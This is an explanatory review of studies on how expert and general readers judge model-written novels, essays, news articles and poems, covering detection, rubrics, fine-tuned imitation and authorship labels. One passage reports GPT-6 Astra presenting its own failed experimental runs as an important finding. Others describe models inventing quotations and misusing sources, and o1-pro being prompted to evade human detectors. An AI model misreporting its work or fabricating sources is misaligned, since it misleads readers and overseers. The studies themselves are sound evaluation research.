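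Two smaller models acted as editors and listed faults. Stories that Opus wrote alone drew an average of 208 complaints at 20 pages and 201 at 100 pages, while Magnet's drew 84 and 86. These counts are a poor measure of the effect of length, because at both lengths the editors commented on the story as a whole, five random sections and five random sentences, so a story five times as long gave them little more to complain about. Many complaints were also about rhythm or chapter endings, not consistency. The editors' scores out of 100 are a slightly better measure. The score for Opus alone fell from 76.8 at 20 pages to 71.0 at 100, and Magnet's fell from 82.6 to 79.6, but the score for one of the other systems rose.

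The researchers, who built Magnet, checked 320 of the complaints against the stories without knowing which system had written the story or which model each complaint came from. They agreed with 85% of one editor's complaints and 82.5% of the other's. Nobody read the stories to look for contradictions that both editors had missed, so the check couldn't find any.

Magnet's design may also cause abandoned threads, which this check would miss. Its characters' actions became repetitive after about 15 steps, so the system replaces any goal they haven't reached by then. Every 40 steps it moves the story into new territory, such as from a conflict at work to one in the family. The system writes a bridging paragraph each time, but a dropped goal is an abandoned thread unless the story returns to it.

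### Has anyone read whole novels?

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have had people read complete novels by that year's leading models alongside human ones. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* comes closest. Its assessors also read 15 complete stories, each with 14 chapters and at least 40,000 words, the minimum length for a novel in the Hugo Awards for science fiction. GPT-5, a 2025 model, wrote all of them.

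The assessors scored the stories out of 100 for the solidity and consistency of their worlds. Stories averaged 88 when GPT-5 could see everything it had written so far, 86 with the researchers' memory system and 82 with a rival system. Two readers of the same story differed by 5.5 points on average, so these gaps mean little. The assessors didn't count contradictions at this length and had no human stories for comparison. Small slips do get through, such as a sketchbook cover that changes from green to blue in a shorter story written with the researchers' system.

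Elkins reports that her lab is studying complete AI-generated novels but has not yet published the results. So far, the same model has produced very different fiction depending on the prompts, the workflow and how the researchers accessed it. A verdict on one novel may therefore reflect how it was made as much as which model wrote it.

Reader reviews are another source of judgements on whole books. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* collected ratings and reviews of 600 newly published books, which averaged 121,000 tokens, or about 90,000 words. But reviewers choose their own books, and those who give up on a book early may never review it.

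A recent translation study used a design that would suit novels better. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers read 8,000-word excerpts straight through in both a human and an AI translation, then took a day's break before comparing the two versions in 300-word chunks. With whole novels, readers could find contradictions and dropped plot threads in the full reading and judge the prose in the chunks, though each novel would take a reader about six hours.

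Until someone runs such a study, it is hard to predict how many errors even the best-measured model would make in a full-length book. GPT-5 averaged 0.09 errors per story in stories of about 9,000 words. If errors grow in proportion to length, a 90,000-word novel would contain about one. If they grow with the number of pairs of passages, it would contain about nine.

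## What do judges find in model-written essays and articles?

Non-fiction has to match the outside world, whereas a reader can catch a contradiction in a novel from the text alone. An essay on carbon capture can be consistent and still be wrong, vague or badly sourced, and a judge who knows little about the subject won't notice unless they look things up. Studies seldom ask judges to do that, and usually ask the easier questions of how good the text is or who wrote it.

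### Essays graded blind

Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first large tests with teachers as judges in *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*. They took 90 topics, such as whether schools should teach students to cooperate or to compete, and found one student essay on each. The March 2023 versions of ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote an essay on every topic from a one-line request. Secondary-school teachers in Germany scored the essays on content and command of language.

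The models outscored the students on every criterion, even though their essays were shorter, at about 250 words against the students' average of 339. The researchers had asked for only 200 words because ChatGPT tended to overrun. GPT-4 also scored higher than GPT-3.5 on logical structure, vocabulary, complexity of language and how well it linked its points.

The students were easy to beat on language, though, because their essays came from an online forum where English learners post work for feedback from native speakers. The scoring conditions weren't ideal either. The teachers taught various subjects, including science and religion, and had 30 minutes for the whole questionnaire, partway through an online course about ChatGPT. The researchers had told the teachers how the essays were obtained, so they probably knew that a machine had written some of them.

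Teachers usually score essays with a rubric, a list of headings with points for each, and the choice of headings can decide the winner. Suppose a model's essay on cooperation and competition gives each a neat paragraph and concludes that a balance of both is essential. A student's essay has spelling mistakes and jumps about, but argues that grading pupils against each other teaches them to hide their notes, which undoes any lesson in cooperation. A teacher might score these invented essays as follows:

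| Heading (10 points each) | Model's essay | Student's essay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | 9 | 6 |
| Grammar | 10 | 5 |
| Vocabulary | 9 | 5 |
| Linking of points | 9 | 6 |
| Argument | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 41 | 30 |

Each score is defensible, but the essay that scores half as much for argument wins by 11 points. The student would tie only if argument counted 3.75 times as much as each of the other headings. The headings also overlap, since fluent English earns points under grammar, vocabulary and linking.

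Weighting can't fully explain the 2023 result, because the models also scored higher on the content criteria. But a teacher working quickly may give a fluent essay extra credit for its reasoning, and scoring the criteria separately doesn't rule that out.

*Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 guide for educators, describes a more realistic test at the University of Reading. Researchers slipped ChatGPT's exam answers in among the scripts that academics were marking. The academics gave them marks as good as or better than the students' and almost never flagged them. The guide suggests that markers may be reluctant to flag an answer partly because they can't easily confirm a suspicion, so some may have noticed more than they reported.

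There seems to be no published study in which teachers blindly graded essays by the leading models of 2026 alongside students' work. *Can I Do Better Than AI*, from February 2026, used ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write a medical literature review of 3,260 words. The model took 15 minutes, while a third-year medical student took about seven and a half hours to write a review of similar length. All 42 of the model's references were correct, though parts of its review covered complex science only briefly. The review scored 85%, in the top grade band, but ChatGPT awarded that mark itself, using criteria it had already seen when it wrote the text. The mark is therefore weaker evidence than the comments on references and depth.

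A rubric can also include a separate score for accuracy. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used such a rubric for its participants' essays on blockchain, carbon capture and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, though it did not compare them with essays by models. The graders held a master's degree or a PhD, didn't know which experimental group a writer belonged to, and could look up claims they doubted. They also had a better chance of a bonus if their scores resembled those of other graders, which encourages consistency but works against finding errors. A grader who finds that a central claim is false might give a 3 where everyone else gives an 8, and so be less likely to get the bonus.

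### Can readers tell which articles a model wrote?

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including *The New York Times* and *Scientific American*. A model wrote a counterpart to each one from its headline, subheading, target length and publication name. Judges read the articles in random order and labelled each as human or AI instead of grading its quality. They also marked the words that informed their decision and explained it in a paragraph.

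The researchers first gave five judges with varied backgrounds a batch of 60 articles. Four of the judges, who rarely or never used chatbots for writing, identified 57% of the model's articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for the model's. That is close to guessing, and they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5. The fifth judge edited chatbot text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with a background like the fifth judge's, and all four also did well. This is decent evidence that experience made the difference, although it comes from nine people.

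The five experienced judges went on to four more batches. The first two columns of figures in the table are averages across these judges.

| Articles by | Model articles caught | Human articles wrongly accused | Model articles caught by majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 100% |
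| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| o1-pro, told to hide the signs | 74.0% | 7.3% | 100% |

The judges' majority vote was wrong about one article in 300 and never labeled a human-written article as model-written. A single judge is much less reliable. If five judges each miss 7.3% of model-written articles, the rate for these judges in the first batch, and their mistakes are unrelated, three or more will miss the same article only about once in 290. Their mistakes were probably not closely related, because they looked for different things. Only one noticed the names that models favor, and another looked for unnatural quotations.

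One judge accounts for most of the drop in the last two rows. This person treated slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and o1-pro, an OpenAI model from late 2024, used both often. The judge identified 17% of its ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. To produce the disguised articles, the researchers had paid the judges to list the signs they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write an article that would get past a reader who used it. The other four judges still identified 92.5% of these articles on average, though all five were less confident than before.

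The judges mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25% and originality in 24%. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into these categories, so the figures are approximate. Experienced judges looked for particular words, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed that human reporters repeatedly write "says", while models tend to use "notes" or "explains". Inexperienced judges took any fancy word as a sign of machine writing. They also expected people to write more correctly than machines, but the human articles had more grammatical errors.

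Some of these clues are not faults. Correct grammar doesn't make an article worse, and a human writer who uses "crucial" risks a false accusation. When the experienced judges mistook human writing for a model's, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary. Lack of originality and over-explanation are faults, since they can bore even a reader who has never heard of "AI vocabulary".

The judges rarely cited factual errors as clues, and Russell and colleagues did not check the facts. But the articles almost certainly contained inventions, because the models had only a headline to work from and any new quotation was made up. The o1-pro articles often named real people, and an invented quotation from a real scientist is harder to spot and does more harm than one from an invented person. The judges sometimes said that quotations felt fake, but they were reacting to how the quotations sounded.

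### What Wikipedia editors and students look for

Outside experiments, people judge whether text is AI-generated by whatever rules they have picked up. For *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues collected 11,882 cases from between October 2024 and September 2026 in which English Wikipedia editors tagged a page as AI-generated. The editors gave a reason in 6,046 cases, about half. The researchers also surveyed high school and university students in Vermont about what makes writing seem AI-generated. The 74 completed surveys came from as few as 44 people, because some students answered both before and after a workshop.

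Many of the editors' reasons don't describe a fault in the writing. Editors cited Wikipedia's essay on the signs of AI writing in 40% of them, and a noticeboard for reporting suspected cases in 30%. The reasons included "etc." in 34% of cases. Editors mentioned vocabulary typical of language models in 24% and the same contributor's history of AI use in 22%. The most common complaints about a page's content or style were superficial analysis (16%), promotional tone (13%) and undue emphasis on the subject's significance (9%).

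Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so these percentages mostly reflect their habits. The reasons editors gave also became shorter, from a typical five distinct points in January 2026 to two by August. The share of reasons that cited any feature of the text fell from roughly 80% in December 2025 to under 20% in September 2026, as more editors just linked to the noticeboard. The later tags therefore show which pages the community already suspected, but not what was wrong with them.

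Students and Wikipedia editors described AI writing in nearly opposite ways. Students said it was "super neutral" and showed "refusal to commit to an opinion", while the editors complained that it was "too enthusiastic" or sounded like advertising. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people react to a mismatch between a text and its setting. Friends expect each other to care, whereas an encyclopedia is supposed to be impartial, so each group notices the lapse that matters to it. Both groups may also be right, because models may well write bland messages and gushing encyclopedia entries.

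The study didn't test whether any of the accusations were correct, so it's unclear whether the signs students named are reliable. They can't all be, since students named both long and short sentences as signs of AI, and one student said that AI writing has extremely formal grammar and also many grammatical errors. More than 90% of students felt they could at least sometimes recognize AI writing, much like the inexperienced judges of news articles, who were confident even though they were guessing.

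### Sources that don't support the text

Wikipedia's rules require articles to rest on published sources, so its editors sometimes check sources that essay graders and article judges skip. They complain that some references don't exist, which they can often discover quickly from a dead link or an invalid ISBN. Other references are real but too vague to be useful, such as a link to a website's front page or a book with no page number. Real sources that the article misreports are a worse problem, and an editor can catch them only by finding and reading the source.

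Editors also objected to connections that no source makes. One editor called an article "SYNTHy", after Wikipedia's ban on synthesis, which means combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Suppose one source records that a town's bridge opened in 1931, another records that its population grew during the 1930s, and a model cites both to claim that the bridge "spurred a decade of growth". Both citations are genuine and both facts are true, but neither source shows that the bridge caused the growth, and a judge who only checks the two facts separately will miss this.

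A weaker version of the same fault adds a comment to the end of a plain fact, as in "The bridge opened in 1931, highlighting the town's commitment to progress." Editors used labels such as undue emphasis on association, broader trends and legacy for claims like this. The comment sounds like analysis but gives the reader nothing to check, and a busy reader may take it as an explanation of why the bridge matters.

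None of the labels for invented or misread sources was among the 25 most common, so editors applied each of them at most 83 times. These counts may understate the problem, because editors split it among dozens of labels and checking a footnote can take half an hour, while noticing the word "pivotal" takes a second. There is also no human baseline, and people who write for Wikipedia misread sources too.

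### Research reports held to a staff standard

Staff at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, graded models on tasks from the organization's own work. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, including drafting short research reports, planning research and designing graphics (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee, and got one attempt without human help.

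In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded the models' work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that 65% of the job is done, since a model may have met the easier criteria.

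In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The figure was correct but the explanation was wrong, and a reader could only discover this by looking at how Astra had set up the experiment.

Across the October round, according to Mantell and Stewart, the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. They fell short on open-ended ones, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Models that anyone can download struggled even with well-defined tasks.

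The next round, in November, tested newer models. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six met the staff standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Epoch's two rounds are the most current evidence about model-written reports, but the October average covers graphics and data tools as well as writing. The graders were deciding whether a machine could do their own organization's work, which may have made them strict. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, so the scores leave out some of the work that models can do.

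### Faults shared with fiction

Judges make many of the same complaints about model-written articles as about model-written fiction. In the study of news articles, 63% of GPT-4o's pieces and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's included someone called Emily or Sarah, much as the story-writing models kept using the name Elias. Models write weak dialogue in stories, and the quotations in their articles all sound alike and resemble the surrounding prose. Both stories and articles tend to end on an uplifting note. One judge recognized GPT-4o by a conclusion in which a "testament" served "as a beacon of hope and inspiration".

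The same habit that gives fiction a lighthouse keeper called Elias can do more damage in non-fiction, where an invented expert called Sarah is a false source and not just a cliché. Reading the article closely may not reveal that she is invented, so somebody has to search for her name, just as somebody has to open the footnote about the bridge or inspect the failed runs behind the 22%.

Judges of stories object that the narrator spells out the theme, but the complaint about essays is nearly the reverse. The students in Vermont objected that AI writing avoids taking a position, and the copy-editors who marked slop in news articles faulted a film review for giving no opinion of the film. Wikipedia's editors saw too much opinion, but Wikipedia articles aren't supposed to have any. The students were describing AI writing in general rather than judging particular essays, so it would take a blind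 comparison, with a separate score for the strength of the argument, to show whether current models' essays avoid taking sides.

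## Why do expert and general readers reach different verdicts?

When critics and ordinary readers disagree about model writing, they have usually read different things. Critics compared GPT-4 with Patricio Pron, while business students compared a small fine-tuned model with average writers, so their verdicts could differ because of the readers or because of the texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* by showing both kinds of reader the same pairs of excerpts, in which MFA writers and models imitated famous authors.

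### The same excerpts, two groups of readers

For each of the 50 authors, three of the 28 MFA writers wrote an imitation of up to 450 words, which gave 150 human excerpts. In the prompting condition, the researchers paired each of these with an excerpt by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50 from each model. In the fine-tuning condition, they trained 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the books of one living author. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which they paired with each of the three human excerpts for that author, making 90 pairs.

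Three MFA readers judged each pair, drawn from the 28 who had written the human excerpts, and nobody judged their own work. Each pair was also judged by 19 or 21 general readers from a panel of 516 college graduates born in the United States or Britain. Some judgements were about which excerpt was better written, and others about which was closer to the original author's style. The researchers collected 10,920 judgements in all. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

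| Condition | Question | MFA readers: odds ratio | MFA readers: model's win rate | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: model's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompting | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning | Quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuning | Style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

Each odds ratio in the table is the square of the model's simple odds of winning. For a win rate of p,

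odds ratio = (p/(1 − p))²

A win rate of 0.74 gives a ratio of (0.74/0.26)², or about 8.1, which matches the reported 8.16 apart from rounding. The win rates in the prompting rows come from the reverse calculation, r/(1 + r), where r is the square root of the ratio. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the MFA readers as having a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing over prompted text, but these readers chose the human excerpt between two and a half and three times as often as the model's.

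With prompting alone, the two groups were 30 points apart on quality, with experts favoring the human writing and general readers somewhat favoring the models'. General readers saw no difference in style. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a similar result from a *New York Times* quiz in March 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. However, participants chose to take the quiz, and the result depends on which passages the newspaper picked.

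After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model's writing, and the gap between them on quality fell to 12 points. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports no significant difference between the groups at this stage. This companion paper used the same MFA readers but a smaller panel of 131 general readers, which was probably too small to show a difference. It counts one majority verdict per pair, so it compares 62% with 69% over 90 pairs, and chance could easily produce that difference. In the larger study, the remaining gap is clearly statistically significant on quality and more narrowly so on style.

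Counting by majority also makes the experts' preference look stronger. The companion paper reports that experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time under prompting, while the table above implies about 73%. Both figures can be right, because if three readers each independently choose the human text 73.5% of the time, at least two of them will do so in 83% of pairs.

### What fine-tuning changed

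To train each copy of GPT-4o, the researchers bought the author's complete works as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then trained the copy to produce the original passage when given the description and asked to write it in the author's voice. They left out the passage used in the contest. To check that the new excerpts did not copy it, they measured shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1 and got scores between 0.16 and 0.23.

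The comparison was uneven at this stage. The MFA writers worked from 20 sample excerpts and whatever they already knew of the author, whom they had been free to choose. Fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as much text as the prompt. This difference may not matter to someone deciding whether to hire a writer or train a model, but it means the result doesn't show that the model learns a style better than a person does from the same material. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also acknowledge that MFA writers may not be especially good mimics.

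Fine-tuning mainly changed the experts' verdicts. Prompted GPT-4o beat the human excerpt in only 12% of their majority verdicts, while the fine-tuned versions won about five times as often. General readers' verdicts on GPT-4o hardly changed, because it was already their favorite of the three prompted models. Part of the rise from 57% to 70% in the table therefore comes from dropping the other two, Claude and Gemini, from the comparison.

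Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the experts' change in preference to fine-tuning, which removes the tics of machine prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. When the models were prompted rather than fine-tuned, the odds that an MFA reader would choose an excerpt for its style were lower by a factor of 6.3 at the top of Pangram's scale than at the bottom.

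That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Pangram separated prompted model text from human text almost perfectly, so in this condition its score is nearly a label for who wrote the excerpt. The factor of 6.3 is also almost exactly the inverse of the 0.16 odds ratio in the table, which suggests that the analysis mostly restates the finding that MFA readers preferred human excerpts. Clichés accounted for an estimated 16% of the effect before fine-tuning and close to none of it afterwards. Three measured features of style together accounted for only 25%, so most of what put the experts off is still unidentified.

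The fine-tuned model won more than half the choices on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28. Its lead was statistically significant for 26 authors on style and 21 on quality. How much an author had published made no visible difference. But general readers made 63 of the 72 choices per author on each question, so these pooled figures are weak evidence about the experts. The MFA readers made 270 choices on quality, and the 95% interval for the share favoring the fine-tuned model runs from about 52% to 63%, so they did prefer its prose, but perhaps only slightly.

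### The reasons readers gave

Both groups had to justify each choice in a few sentences. General readers often praised a text because it "flows well" or was "easier to follow", and called it moving or powerful without saying why. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often quoted specific lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, a character's motives, and whether an image served the theme. They were also paid more, so some of the extra length may just reflect extra effort.

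Expert and general readers can notice the same feature of a text and judge it differently. In one study example, an expert and a general reader compared the same two excerpts about a man called Kant emailing his family, friends and coworkers. One excerpt was full of internet slang. The expert liked the slang because it suggested Kant's age and what kind of person he was. The general reader had to reread that excerpt, found its conversational style hard to follow, and preferred the other for its simple language. Another general reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for long sentences, so this reader was objecting to something the imitation got right.

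In other cases the experts did seem to notice more. Two of them separately rejected the same imitation of Annie Ernaux, in which a father and daughter eat at an expensive restaurant, because the narrator keeps explaining their discomfort about class. Both praised the rival version, where the narrator watches a rich girl eating and remarks, "I didn't know what yogurt was." That line conveys the class difference without naming it. A reader who values clarity could reasonably see the explanation as a strength.

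Expert and general readers could also agree. For an imitation of Marilynne Robinson, the MFA writer and the fine-tuned model both wrote about a longed-for berry, a missing woman called Sylvie, and a statue contrasted with Lot's wife. Both versions used this material because the brief described the content of a real passage by Robinson in detail, so the judges were comparing two ways of writing up someone else's ideas. The expert and the general reader quoted in the paper both preferred the model's version. The expert pointed to the rhythm of its short parallel clauses, and the general reader thought the image of the berry was beautiful.

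### Writers learn what they chose

A few weeks later, the researchers told the writers which excerpts were the model's and interviewed 21 of them for about an hour each. Several were shaken. One was "pretty horrified" to have misjudged their ability to spot AI writing. Another asked about their own work, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" A third was more disappointed at having chosen the AI's writing than at losing to it, because "you want to always be picking the person".

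Some writers reconsidered how they had judged. One admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having overlooked something stranger and newer. If that is common, experts reading a batch of short excerpts may judge more like general readers than they would with a book they had chosen. Others decided that the value of writing lies outside the finished text, for instance in the thinking a person does while writing, which comparing finished texts can't measure.

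The interviews probably make the writers' results look worse than they were. Before each interview, the researchers sent the writer 15 pairs of excerpts. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five the writer had preferred the AI excerpt to a colleague's. The writers' reactions were sincere, but the researchers sent them none of the pairs in which the human writer won, which were the large majority in the prompting condition.

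### A preference model for every reader

Marco and colleagues examined the texts that readers scored highly to find how the readers differed. They pooled five earlier collections containing 1,471 stories and the scores of 101 judges, and used software to measure 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary variety, range of topics and changes of mood.

They then built a separate model of each judge's preferences. For every pair of stories that a judge had scored differently, they subtracted the lower-scored story's 17 measurements from the higher-scored story's. A random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees, learned to predict the preferred story from these differences. The researchers could then see which features it relied on most for that judge. When they sorted all 101 judges by these results, without using information about who was an expert,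 two groups emerged.

For one group, mostly general readers, sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered most. Most critics and professional writers fell into the other group, for whom the important features were the range of themes, sentence rhythm, the variety of rhetorical devices and how feeling changes through a story. The creative writing students from *A Confederacy of Models* were split between the two.

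AI stories received 58% of the choices among the business students, 23% among the writing students, 13% among the critics who read Pron, and 2% among the experts who read the *New Yorker* stories. Marco and colleagues attribute these differences to how closely the AI stories matched what each audience valued. The small model's synopses largely resembled the human ones in the features that the business students rewarded. But Pron's and GPT-4's synopses barely overlapped, and every critic's favorite texts were on Pron's side.

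The two profiles are plausible, but the evidence for them has a serious gap. No judge read stories from more than one collection, so experts and general readers judged different stories, as they did in the original studies. A feature can only help to predict a judge's choices if it varies among the stories that the judge read, so the critics' profiles might have looked different if they had read the business students' synopses. Only 13 of the 101 judges come from the two collections that experts judged. The method also shows that a feature matters to a reader but not whether the reader wants more or less of it, so the researchers had to infer this from the average story each group liked. The reasons given in the MFA study are better evidence because both groups read the same excerpts, and they describe much the same divide between ease of reading and distinctive voice.

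### Poems by ChatGPT, stories in an Italian library

The best-known case of general readers preferring a machine's writing is in poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, compared poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, with the first five short poems that ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, wrote in the style of each. In one experiment, 1,634 people read ten poems each and guessed which were written by humans, doing slightly worse than chance. In another, summarized by Nature Asia, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, and those who weren't told who wrote them rated the AI poems higher.

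Porter and Machery think the AI poems won because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses, they said more often of the human poems than of the AI poems that they didn't make sense. Poems that need several readings are at a disadvantage with people who read them only once, and few participants had much practice with poetry. About 90% read it a few times a year or less, and two thirds did not know their assigned poet at all.

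Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts that explanation but disputes the word "indistinguishable". Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found that nearly all the AI poems used a regular meter and four-line stanzas with simple rhymes, regardless of which poet they were meant to imitate. A crude rule based on those forms correctly classifies about 88% of both the AI and the human poems. The difference was easy to see, but the participants did not know what to look for. Davis thinks the real Whitman poem is incomparably better than its imitation, but he grants that it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer the cheerful, shallow imitation. He also suspects that more popular poets, such as Kipling or Frost, would have done better against ChatGPT.

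In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave volunteers at a public library in Italy three complete, unsigned stories of about 1,300 to 1,800 words. ChatGPT-4o wrote two of them, and the third came from Alberto Moravia's *Roman Tales* (1954). Among the 18 readers who scored all three, the AI stories averaged 7.33 and 7.42 out of 10, and Moravia's averaged 6.83. Readers' scores for any one story typically differed by about two points, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance. Farrell had also chosen the AI stories that earlier participants were most likely to mistake for human work, which favors the AI stories. At most, the result shows that they were not at a clear disadvantage.

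None of the library readers mentioned language errors in the AI stories, although translators and translation students who read the same stories in Farrell's earlier experiments had noted grammatical errors and phrasing borrowed from English. Farrell also lists contradictions in the plots. The task may explain part of the difference, because the translators had been asked to pick out the AI writing, while the library readers had only to say how much they liked each story. One reader thought an AI story might be by Cesare Pavese, a contemporary of Moravia, and Moravia's story reminded someone of the English novelist Nick Hornby.

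### Sharper eyes, trained taste or short texts?

If experts simply notice more, general readers should agree with them once they learn where to look. Some evidence supports this. Experts tied their judgements to particular lines, and the Italian translators caught errors that the library readers missed. Noticing can also be taught, at least when the task is to identify AI text. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, readers found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. Readers who got feedback on their guesses partly unlearned that assumption.

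General readers sometimes preferred the models' text, whereas missing its faults would only have left them indifferent. They had no preference about the prompted models' style, but they chose the models' text for its quality 57% of the time, and they rated ChatGPT's poems above those of famous poets. They said the machine text was easier to follow, which would explain either an attraction to it or a dislike of the human text.

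That points to taste. The readers of the Kant excerpts saw the same things and disagreed only about whether they liked them, so reading more closely would not settle their disagreement. MFA readers have also learned their preferences partly from one another, and in this study they were judging human excerpts by people with the same training. One of the writers said that the MFA pushes students toward a specific and rather odd way of writing, and another compared the sameness of AI prose with the sameness that the programs produce. MFA readers agreed with each other much more than general readers did, which fits a shared taste but would also fit a shared ability to spot faults.

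The effect of fine-tuning is consistent with both explanations. Training on prize-winning authors' books removed clichés that a sharp reader would notice, but it also moved the prose toward the kind of writing that MFA programs admire. A better test would train general readers to spot the faults that experts mark, then check whether their preferences change or only how they describe the writing.

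Readers trained in literature do not always agree with critics, either. Davis describes a study, published by the critic I. A. Richards in 1929, in which students commented on 13 poems without knowing who wrote them. By George Orwell's account, they praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes and were cool toward a sonnet by John Donne, who was then at the height of his reputation. Experts may rely on names and context more than they realize, and a blind test removes both.

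Everyone in the MFA study read the same 450-word excerpts, so length cannot explain why expert and general readers differed. The short length may explain why they came to agree about the fine-tuned models. Those models had trained only on passages of 250 to 650 words, so the task matched their training. The brief also supplied the events, so neither the models nor the human writers had to plan a plot or an ending. Experts in *Art or Artifice?* found the models of 2023 very weak at both. Chakrabarty and Dhillon decline to draw conclusions about long texts from their results.

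The two groups might disagree more again about longer texts. The Italian readers enjoyed complete stories despite their errors, so general readers may forgive a contradiction that an editor would not. Alternatively, both groups might find a whole novel equally boring. A study could test this by giving both panels complete stories by fine-tuned models and by human writers, but none appears to exist yet.

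## Does knowing that a machine wrote the text change the judgement?

Blind tests hide the author, but readers outside a study usually know who wrote a book, or think they do. Some authors have lost publishing deals after people accused them of using AI, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026). Researchers can test whether such a belief changes how readers judge a story by keeping the text the same and changing only what they tell readers about who wrote it.

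### One text, two labels

In the basic experiment, researchers give the same story to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did. If they do this with a model's story and with a person's, they get four average ratings, as in this invented example:

| Story by | Label says "person" | Label says "AI" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| A person | 4.4 | 4.0 |

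Both stories score 0.4 lower under the AI label than under the human label. Under the same label, the model's story scores 0.2 higher than the person's. If a study used only true labels, the model's story would score 4.2 and the person's 4.4, so the person's story would wrongly rank higher. Adding a group that sees no label can show whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them.

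In *Bot or not* (2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University took three short stories by people, had ChatGPT write a counterpart to each, and gave each of 1,682 adults one of the six. They told half the readers the true author and the other half the wrong one, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报 in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). Readers found the ChatGPT stories better written and more absorbing. They also gave higher scores on both counts to stories labelled as human-written, whoever had written them. ChatGPT stories that readers believed were by people got the highest ratings, the publisher said in a statement quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

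The result about labels is firmer than the result about quality. Each story appeared under both labels, so an unusually good or bad story could not bias that comparison. The comparison between ChatGPT and people rests on only three stories each, and different stories might have given a different result. They did two years earlier, when Haoran Chu of the University of Florida and a co-author ran experiments with over 2,000 readers. Those readers generally found the human stories more absorbing than ChatGPT's, as the researchers explained in Stuff (2024). They also gave lower ratings to any story labelled as AI-written, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024).

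### Queneau on the bus

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one dull anecdote, about an argument on a bus, in 99 different styles. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same 30 styles. They asked 556 people to compare five pairs each and choose the text that better matched the style. Thirteen language models did the same task. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

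| Labels | People | Model judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points. With true labels, people split almost evenly, which would have hidden the slight preference for GPT-4's versions that they showed when judging blind. The true-label and swapped-label figures average 54.7%, close to the blind result, so true labels lowered GPT-4's share about as much as swapped labels raised it.

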